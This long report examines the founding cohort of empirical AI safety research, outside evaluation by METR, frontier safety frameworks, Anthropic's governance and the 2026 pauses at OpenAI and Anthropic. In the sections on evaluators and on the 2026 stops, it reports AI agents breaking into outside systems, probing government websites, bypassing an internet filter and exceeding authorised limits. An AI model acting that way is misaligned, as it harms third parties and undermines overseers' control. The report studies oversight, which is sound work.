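In September 2026 Anthropic asked METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Blaze, a partisan outlet, attacked the choice in *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which relied on the New York Post. The article objected that METR came out of an organisation led by Dario Amodei's former housemate and colleague. It also pointed to METR's connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky.

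The Blaze has its facts about Christiano right, although METR has been separate from ARC since 2023. But it treats two opposing biases as one. Old friendships might make METR lenient with Anthropic, while a shared belief that AI could be catastrophic would make it more likely to find danger. The second bias would produce findings that embarrass Anthropic, and some of METR's findings have. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

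Access is a bigger problem for METR than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not own shares in, or depend on, a company it evaluates, and METR takes no fees. But METR can't evaluate companies unless they let it in, and until recently their terms gave them a lot of control. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not do so, and asked for no redactions, but an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

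The terms improved in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still require redactions, which METR can object to in public. Anthropic also still decides which evaluators to invite, and SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews its work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs permission to publish.

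On 5 November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably a large part of the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold and that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR does the company favours.

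However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who is its responsible scaling officer, conceded that this made the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That may well be true, but outsiders then have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, which is when an evaluator's friendships and beliefs matter most.

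Cotra (2026) had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify a company as an accountant would. Evaluators have to use judgement, and other researchers can correct bad judgement only if they can see the evidence. Her argument applies to any evaluator, however independent. It is a better answer to the Blaze than a list of METR's critical findings, because people who can check the evidence don't need to trust whoever collected it.

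Choosing evaluators from outside this circle creates other problems. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that nobody who does significant other business with a laboratory should do this job. Government institutes avoid that conflict, but the British and American ones also recruited their leading scientists from among the people who wrote the 2016 to 2019 papers. Anyone with long experience of testing frontier models has probably worked at one of a few companies or with people who did.

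## Where is the founding cohort now, and how much of the field descends from it?

The founding cohort here means everyone who wrote at least one of seven papers, published between 2016 and 2019, that set out the empirical safety agendas or first put them into practice. The papers list 40 names in total, but many repeat, so the cohort has 23 people.

| Subject of the paper | Authors | New to the count |
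|---|---|---|
| Five concrete safety problems (2016) | 6 | 6 |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | 6 | 4 |
| Gridworlds (2017) | 8 | 5 |
| Debate (2018) | 3 | 1 |
| Amplification (2018) | 3 | 1 |
| Reward modelling (2018) | 6 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning language models (2019) | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each co-wrote five of the seven papers. The other two, on gridworlds and reward modelling, were DeepMind projects. Without the 2017 paper on human preferences, the cohort would split into two groups with no paper in common, 13 people around Amodei and Christiano and 10 around Jan Leike and Shane Legg.

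A different choice of papers would change the total a little. Dropping either the gridworlds paper or the 2019 paper would remove four people, and adding OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries would add three. Counting only authors is a bigger weakness, because it leaves out people who contributed in other ways. Beth Barnes helped hire OpenAI's raters and later founded METR, but she wrote none of the seven papers. Daniela Amodei, who managed safety teams at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped fund the work, didn't write any of them either.

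### The 23 people

The table lists each person's employer at the time of their first paper in the set and their most recent position confirmed by a public document from 2024 or later. People marked "unconfirmed" may still work in the field.

| Person | Employer then | Latest confirmed post | Present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Anthropic, head of interpretability (late 2026) | Safety |
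| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Anthropic, alignment research (April 2026) | Safety |
| Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI | Anthropic, interpretability (2025) | Safety |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Google DeepMind, AGI safety (2025) | Safety |
| Tom Everitt | DeepMind | Google DeepMind, AGI safety (2025) | Safety |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Anthropic, chief executive (November 2026) | Company leadership |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Anthropic, chief compute officer (late 2026) | Company leadership |
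| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Google DeepMind, co-founder (2025) | Company leadership |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, chief scientist (2026) | Company leadership |
| Alec Radford | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, adviser (2025) | Capabilities |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Alignment Research Center, head (November 2026) | Government or non-profit |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, chief scientist (2026) | Government or non-profit |
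| Buck Shlegeris | OpenAI | Redwood Research, co-founder (2025) | Government or non-profit |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | UC Berkeley, professor, and Transluce, co-founder (2024) | University |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Andrew Lefrancq | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
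| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| David Krueger | Mila, Montreal (DeepMind intern) | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Vishal Maini | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Nisan Stiennon | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

Fourteen people have a confirmed post. Five do safety research at a company, four help lead a company, three work mainly for a government body or non-profit, one is a professor, and one advises a company on building models.

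Twelve of the 23 worked at OpenAI at some point, including Olah and Leike, who joined after their first paper in the set. Of the ten whose current posts are confirmed, none is now an OpenAI employee and five are at Anthropic. Before taking their current posts, Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

Christiano is the hardest person to assign to one organization. Besides running ARC and advising CAISI, the US government's testing institute, he has recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, gave him a seat on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial arm, according to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

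Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, but that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His research is at ARC, which is why the table lists him under non-profits. He puts the research's chance of success at closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The table gives each person one label, so it doesn't show that he also advises a government institute that tests AI models and sits on OpenAI's board.

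### Are the company leaders doing safety work?

Of the 14 people confirmed, nine work on safety, five of them as researchers in companies and four at universities, non-profits and government bodies. The other five are Radford, who counts as capabilities, and four company leaders, who could count as either. The safety total is 13 (57% of all 23) if the leaders are included and nine (39%) if they are not.

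Neither rule suits all four leaders. Legg sponsored DeepMind's AGI safety team in 2024 and co-wrote its research plan in 2025, so he can fairly be counted under safety. Brown obtains the computing power for Anthropic's models. Schulman is chief scientist of a company that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started in 2025 and that released a model with 975 billion parameters in July 2026. Both jobs are mostly capabilities work, regardless of what Brown and Schulman hope it will lead to. That gives ten people in safety, three in capabilities, and Amodei unclassified. He runs a company that does both on a huge scale, and classifying him would require a judgment about whether Anthropic makes AI safer on balance.

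The number of safety workers in the cohort depends more on the nine unconfirmed people than on whether the leaders count. It ranges from nine, if none of the unconfirmed people works on safety and the leaders are excluded, to 22, if all of them do and the leaders are included.

The confirmed posts probably make the cohort look more successful than it was, because people who become prominent are easier to follow. Seven of the eight people who wrote more than one of the papers have a confirmed post, compared with seven of the other 15. The confirmed posts also cover the OpenAI and Google Brain side better than DeepMind's. Six of the ten people in the DeepMind group are unconfirmed, compared with three of the 13 in the group around Amodei and Christiano.

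### The field around them

Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey found only five organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that ten years later the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

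McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety and added up the results. The estimates are weakest for the big AI companies, where safety research is hard to separate from ordinary product work. Even a member of DeepMind's AGI safety team could give only a wide range for the team's size. A list of organisations also tends to miss professors and students who study, say, the robustness of neural networks without calling it AI safety, so the count for universities may be too low.

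Counts of the field also differ in whom they include. Rob Wiblin's figure of hundreds of interpretability researchers in 2025 would be a large part of McAleese's 600, although interpretability is only one of many technical subjects, so the two were probably counting different kinds of people.

Even if all 23 members of the cohort still worked on AI safety, they would make up about 2% of the field, based on a rough estimate of its size. Any influence they have now must come through other people, ideas or institutions.

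The estimates also show how new most of the field is. If the number of technical researchers grew from 300 to 600 in three years, at least half of those working in 2025 had joined since the 2022 estimate, and more than half if anyone left in the meantime. Most therefore arrived around or after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the seven papers were three to six years old. Some may have read the papers first and others may have been drawn in by the chatbot or the salaries, but they can't be told apart from a headcount.

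Counting names on papers is another way to measure the cohort's share. DeepMind's 2025 research plan had about 30 authors, three of them from the cohort (Everitt, Krakovna and Legg). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey from the same year with a similar number of authors, had only one cohort member, Wu. But this count gives a newcomer the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it may leave out someone who trained half the authors. Comparing companies by their number of papers is even less reliable, because some publish many short notes and others a few long reports, and all of them keep some safety work private.

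The share of top jobs is much larger. Members of the cohort co-founded Anthropic, ARC, Redwood Research and Transluce, and METR began as a team at ARC. Irving and Christiano have held senior posts at the British and American institutes. This measure is biased, because following 23 people's careers produces a list of the organisations they founded and leaves out groups such as Apollo Research, Goodfire and most university laboratories. Counting everyone at the organisations the cohort founded doesn't help either, because Anthropic alone had nearly five times as many staff in September 2026 as McAleese's estimate for the entire field a year earlier, and most of them were not safety researchers.

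### Training programmes

Many newcomers now enter through training programmes such as MATS. The MATS page *Paul Christiano* lists him as an adviser on subjects from evaluations and AI control to formal theory. A mentor who meets a student regularly can pass on much more than a paper can, so these programmes are probably the cohort's most direct way to influence new researchers. Most mentors come from outside the cohort, so the programmes also spread other people's influence.

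The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports MATS's survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ended in 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 78% said they were working on alignment, either at an organisation or independently, and about 1% said they were working on capabilities.

Those figures are impressive, but only 46% of alumni replied, and people who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey about it. Of the 72 who replied, 56 (78%) were working on alignment. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. A programme reporting on its own graduates also has little incentive to track down people who left the field. Nor can the survey show what the programme added, since people who apply to spend months on alignment research already want to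 do it.

A smaller programme called SPAR is an example of influence without a shared employer. One of its projects, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), revisits DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds with language models as the agents. It cites *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper on human preferences. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites the debate, amplification and reward-modelling papers and at least five of Irving's later works.

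Citations like these are good evidence that people still use the cohort's ideas, but we can learn little from them about who became a researcher because of the cohort. The SPAR paper also cites François Chollet's essay on measuring intelligence, for example, which doesn't imply that Chollet trained its authors.

### Where the cohort got its ideas

The cohort credited its own predecessors in its papers. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their way of learning from human comparisons followed the same basic approach as Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014. Their method of asking people for comparisons closely followed another 2012 paper, and their formula for predicting people's choices dates from 1952.

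The 2017 team mainly added scale. Akrour's group had worked with systems that could move in four ways and had described the important features of each task by hand. The 2017 team handled robots with dozens of moving parts, and Atari games without hand-described features. By showing people short clips instead of whole runs, they collected around a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

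Christiano and colleagues called amplification very similar to Expert Iteration, a method for training programs to play board games. In a game, the rules determine who has won. Christiano's team showed that similar training could work without such an outside measure.

The DeepMind researchers drew more on the older theoretical tradition. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues said that other researchers had already discussed most of their eight problems. They took the problem of safely interrupting an agent from a paper by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the absent supervisor problem from Armstrong alone. They also cited MIRI's work on agents that resist being switched off.

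Three of the eight people who built the gridworlds had links to Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal agents. Leike took his doctorate under Hutter at the Australian National University, then held a six-month fellowship at the Oxford institute. Everitt was also at the Australian university, and Legg had published with Hutter in 2007. The empirical agendas broke with the theoretical tradition over method, but their teams recruited some people who had trained in it.

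MIRI continued to supply researchers later, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, is another independent source. Its researchers studied how a robot and a person can work towards the person's goals when only the person knows those goals. Both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 preferences paper cite this work, and Christiano and colleagues said their setting could be seen as a special case of it. Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of DeepMind's AGI safety team, did his doctorate at CHAI, and Anca Dragan, who has headed DeepMind's wider safety organisation, was a professor at Berkeley. So the people who came to lead one of the largest company safety groups developed their expertise outside the cohort, although Legg sponsored them and two of the gridworlds authors worked alongside them.

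More of the founding cohort came from ordinary machine learning than from any safety organisation. Schulman learned reinforcement learning from the roboticist Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley and helped to found OpenAI before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Amodei moved from biophysics to speech recognition at Baidu before working on safety. Both became good researchers without a safety programme, and much of what they brought to safety was skill they had learned elsewhere.

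### What a shared employer or paper can show

Co-authorship does not reliably show who in the field descends from whom. Christiano co-wrote at least one of the seven papers with each of 15 of the other 22 members of the cohort, and the remaining seven all co-wrote one with Leike, so everyone is within two steps of Christiano. If those links counted as descent, he would be an ancestor of DeepMind's whole gridworlds team, even though most of them never wrote any of these papers with him and they had their own research programme and teachers.

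A line between two co-authors also doesn't show who influenced whom. Radford is on the 2019 paper with Christiano and Irving, but he had led the work on GPT-2, the model they were training, so on that project they depended on his skills at least as much as he did on theirs. Mario Szegedy, who co-wrote a recent debate paper with Irving, won a Gödel Prize, one of the highest awards in theoretical computer science, in 2001. Irving may have interested him in AI safety, but Szegedy was already an established researcher.

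Shared employers are even weaker evidence of descent, because people choose where to work. Many who joined OpenAI in its early years did so because they already worried about AI. If they later did safety work at Anthropic, they may have learned to do it at OpenAI, or OpenAI may just have been where people with that worry gathered. Their careers would look almost the same either way. Nobody went straight from OpenAI's main alignment team to Anthropic, which counts against a simple account of one team growing out of the other.

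A better test is whether someone worked under a member of the cohort for some time and then continued the same kind of research elsewhere. Neel Nanda passes, having gone from Olah's team to lead DeepMind's. Barnes more or less passes too, through her time at ARC, though Christiano had not been testing models for dangerous abilities at OpenAI.

The lineage is harder to trace after one more generation. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote their critical study of sparse autoencoders with both Nanda and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who came to interpretability by a different route. Kantamneni and Engels could fairly be called either Olah's intellectual grandchildren or Tegmark's students.

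By this stricter test, the cohort's descendants are easiest to find in interpretability, AI-assisted oversight and testing for dangerous capabilities, where a few people started the work and can name those who learned it from them. They are much harder to find elsewhere in the field. Nearly half of McAleese's 1,100 people work on governance and other non-technical subjects, which none of the seven papers was about.

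## Have the safety institutions they built changed what companies do?

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the company decides what to do about it. A frontier safety framework is a company's attempt to make that decision before it has a finished model to sell. People from the early agendas helped invent these frameworks, and events in 2026 tested them harder than anything before.

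### How a framework works

A framework has four parts. A capability threshold is an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model gained it. A test shows whether a model has that ability or is getting close. A required safeguard is the protection the company must have in place for any model that crosses the threshold. A rule sets out what the company must do if the safeguard isn't ready, such as delay the release or stop training.

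Anthropic's handling of biological weapons shows how a threshold, tests and safeguards work together. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical education make and use such a weapon. The tests included trials comparing how well people planned with and without the model's help. The safeguards were filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with these safeguards in place.

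This is probably the clearest case of a framework changing a product, because Anthropic acted on its own tests and not in response to an accident. The framework was also fairly easy to follow in this case. Few customers want help with biological weapons, and Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it never had to apply the rule about missing safeguards.

That rule makes the rest of the framework binding, because without it a company could find a danger, write it down and carry on. The rule is also the part of the framework most likely to cost a company money.

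### From one policy to a legal duty

The evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, developed and named the general idea of a responsible scaling policy. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that he had been refining and promoting the idea, and that he thought such policies would make effective regulation more likely. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly ahead.

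OpenAI followed that December with a draft of its Preparedness Framework, written by the team Madry led. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Dragan and Dafoe, who helped run its safety work, were among those who introduced it. Madry, Dragan and Dafoe were not part of the founding cohort. Its members contributed directly at the beginning, through Christiano and Dario Amodei, whose company published the first such framework.

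The idea then spread well beyond these companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish policies of this kind. In January 2026, little more than two years after a small non-profit proposed the idea, a California law took effect that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The companies still choose their own thresholds, so the law mostly holds them to whatever they have written.

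The companies have also written exceptions into their commitments. In February 2025 Google said its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. That April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promise to stop was then the strictest of the three.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

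Anthropic gave up that promise in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The company replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

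Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops while others continue can make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company of several would delay dangerous AI only a little. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it made the pledge partly to show rivals and governments that a company could bind itself. Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The case against the new policy is that a pledge to pause has value only when pausing would hurt the company. A company in a close race can nearly always say that it lacks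 a significant lead, so the new condition releases Anthropic when the pledge would have mattered most.

Commercial interest best explains why Anthropic withdrew the pledge. No accident prompted the change, and there is no public record of the pledge ever stopping a training run, so Anthropic dropped it before it had held the company back much. The company's founding argument for staying at the frontier now also helped its sales.

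In exchange, outsiders got published reasoning, which is easier to criticise than a company's report that it passed its own tests. METR has already disputed particular claims in the Risk Reports, though such criticism doesn't stop a company from training a model.

### The stops of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did stop work during the year, several times. The dates help to show why.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The break-in is the best explanation for these pauses, since they came after it.

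The Preparedness Framework seems to have had more effect in the same month. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, so the pause followed OpenAI's policy. But an attack a few weeks earlier had shown everyone at the company what agents could do, and it is hard to know how strictly OpenAI would have read its own rules without that attack.

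OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The framework's highest rating delayed the model's release and restricted what people could do with it, but did not prevent the release.

On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press also described the pause as a reaction to something going wrong, but connected it with incidents during the summer, when agents had probed US government websites.

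The following week the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what people had authorised it to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is more impressive than the other stops because OpenAI gave up a planned launch in response to test results. The framework only partly explains the decision, since its thresholds mainly measure what a model can do, and this model's fault was exceeding its instructions. OpenAI also had a business reason to hold it back, as customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorised. The decision applied to only one version of the model, and thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 when he reviewed Anthropic's S-1 a few weeks later.

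In August, Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations for a similar reason. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The company also paused some of the riskier simulated settings in which its models practise tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stopping the evaluations removed the immediate danger, but it also removed one source of evidence about what the models could do.

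The US government had already forced a more complete withdrawal than any Anthropic made under its own policy that year. On 12 June, after US authorities raised national-security concerns, Anthropic cut off all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later the government let selected users, including more than 100 approved US organisations, use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, after the government lifted its remaining restrictions.

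The Defense Department demanded the use of Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and had stopped using its products by October. Anthropic knowingly accepted a commercial loss, which counts against the idea that it abandons its principles whenever they cost it money. But the principle was a contract term about how a customer could use Claude, and it did not address how fast Anthropic should build its next model.

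In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the risk would fall greatly "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two" for alignment research, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. He called for evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, but thezvi concluded from the S-1 that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, the same reasoning as in the February policy.

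No framework required OpenAI to admit evaluators too, yet Altman promised almost at once to match Anthropic's offer, and OpenAI named its first assessors in November. The most likely reason is competition, since OpenAI would have looked as if it had something to hide if it had refused what its closest rival had just offered. The frameworks had spread in much the same way in 2023. This kind of imitation works best for measures that cost little, and giving six evaluators desks and computers costs far less than leaving a model unreleased for half a year.

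In most of these cases, a company stopped because something had gone wrong, and its framework influenced how it stopped and what it did next. This count may slightly understate the frameworks' effect, since accidents that safeguards prevent don't make the news. Companies also have a commercial motive to avoid accidents. Anthropic told investors that it could not get insurance against a catastrophic AI incident because the damages could be so large, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

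The frameworks also had a gap, which became clear in 2026. They mostly covered what the public might do with a released model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on an internal test with reduced safeguards. The companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and in November METR questioned one such judgement by Anthropic.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

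Without a fixed rule about when to pause, much depends on who decides. Anthropic's founders had seen one attempt to control an AI company from above, at OpenAI. Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and had to take him back within five days. Investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

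Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's S-1 describes the five classes of shares that set up this arrangement. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Trust's Class T stock lets it choose most of the directors. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no vote on most matters. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special questions.

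| Decision | Who controls it after the listing |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The Trust |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders |
| Most proposals put to shareholders | The founders |
| Removing the chief executive | The board, where the Trust's four directors would be a majority |

Even if all public shareholders agree, they can't outvote the Trust or the founders. Each founder also has ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%, including the Class F share. A majority of the seven directs that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes at a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

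The new Class F share was meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Before the listing, the main protection was the Trust, whose strength people had doubted for years. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who had helped to design it, explained that, as a failsafe against the trustees, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, pointed out that such changes would not need the trustees' consent. Fortune (June 2026) described a legal paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that investors could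 still end the Trust.

The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly how shareholders might override the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) went through the company's certificate of incorporation in October and found nothing that let shareholders do so without the Trust's consent. Any such power must therefore be in the unpublished agreement.

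According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. He adds that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the employees who pledged the most would have the most say. If he is right, the listing made the Trust safer from investors who want faster growth, but left it dependent on the people it is supposed to oversee.

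The Trust took a long time to get its majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates it to April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The majority was also fragile. On 7 October, according to loops, one of the Trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him on their own while the seat was empty.

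With all four seats filled, the Trust could have Anthropic's chief executive dismissed, but only through the directors it elects. It has no power to do so itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned because Microsoft and the staff, who held valuable shares, wanted him back. Anthropic's staff also hold valuable shares, and the company's share classes would not prevent them from threatening to leave.

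It is also unclear whether the people the Trust appoints would notice a safety problem in time. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither made his career in AI. Still, Narasimhan heads a drug company, so he knows how to run a business that must prove its products are safe before it sells them, which is close to the experience Robinson found missing at OpenAI. The board also put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee, using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual requirement that such a committee be independent.

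If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain members of the company that holds the Class F share, a 450-day transition begins. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear, ending the founders' control. After that, directors will serve three-year terms and come up for election in three groups, which makes a quick takeover harder. The Trust would then have much more power than it does now, but the decisions it was set up to influence may already have been made.

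On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, this promise is stricter than the February policy, which let Anthropic carry on without adequate safeguards if its rivals were close behind.

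Anthropic's legal structure would allow him to keep that promise. In its S-1, the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, and its directors must weigh the public benefit against profit. But the promise was a chief executive's statement on the day of a share sale. If he and the other founders changed their minds, as they did in February, only the directors chosen by the Trust could overrule them from inside the company.

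## Did the same people speed up AI more than they made it safe?

The pauses of 2026 delayed individual models by weeks or months. Some critics think the people behind the safety frameworks had already brought powerful AI forward by much more than that. Members of OpenAI's safety circle wanted language models good enough to discuss human values, so they led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published the equations for building larger models. Then they used RLHF to make the models easier to use and sell, and several of them founded a competitor. According to the critics, each step had a safety rationale but left less time for safety research.

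The fullest version of this charge, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies heavily on Karen Hao's reporting and says it isn't a balanced analysis. The original papers support some of its claims but not others.

### Ten thousand chips

After Christiano's team taught a simulated robot to do backflips, Dario Amodei wanted to try human feedback on a more realistic task. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Alec Radford's first GPT model was too weak for that, so the two men worked together on a stronger one. Radford collected more text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

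Hao reports that this work also helped OpenAI pay for the next model. In April 2019 a few researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last important person at Microsoft who was sceptical about investing in OpenAI. He was impressed enough to let the $1 billion deal go through, and Microsoft agreed to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best Nvidia chips. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train.

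Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as it could and then hold it back, so that it would have time to deal with the dangers before anyone else caught up. The plan to hold the model back failed almost immediately, as OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began selling access to the model in June.

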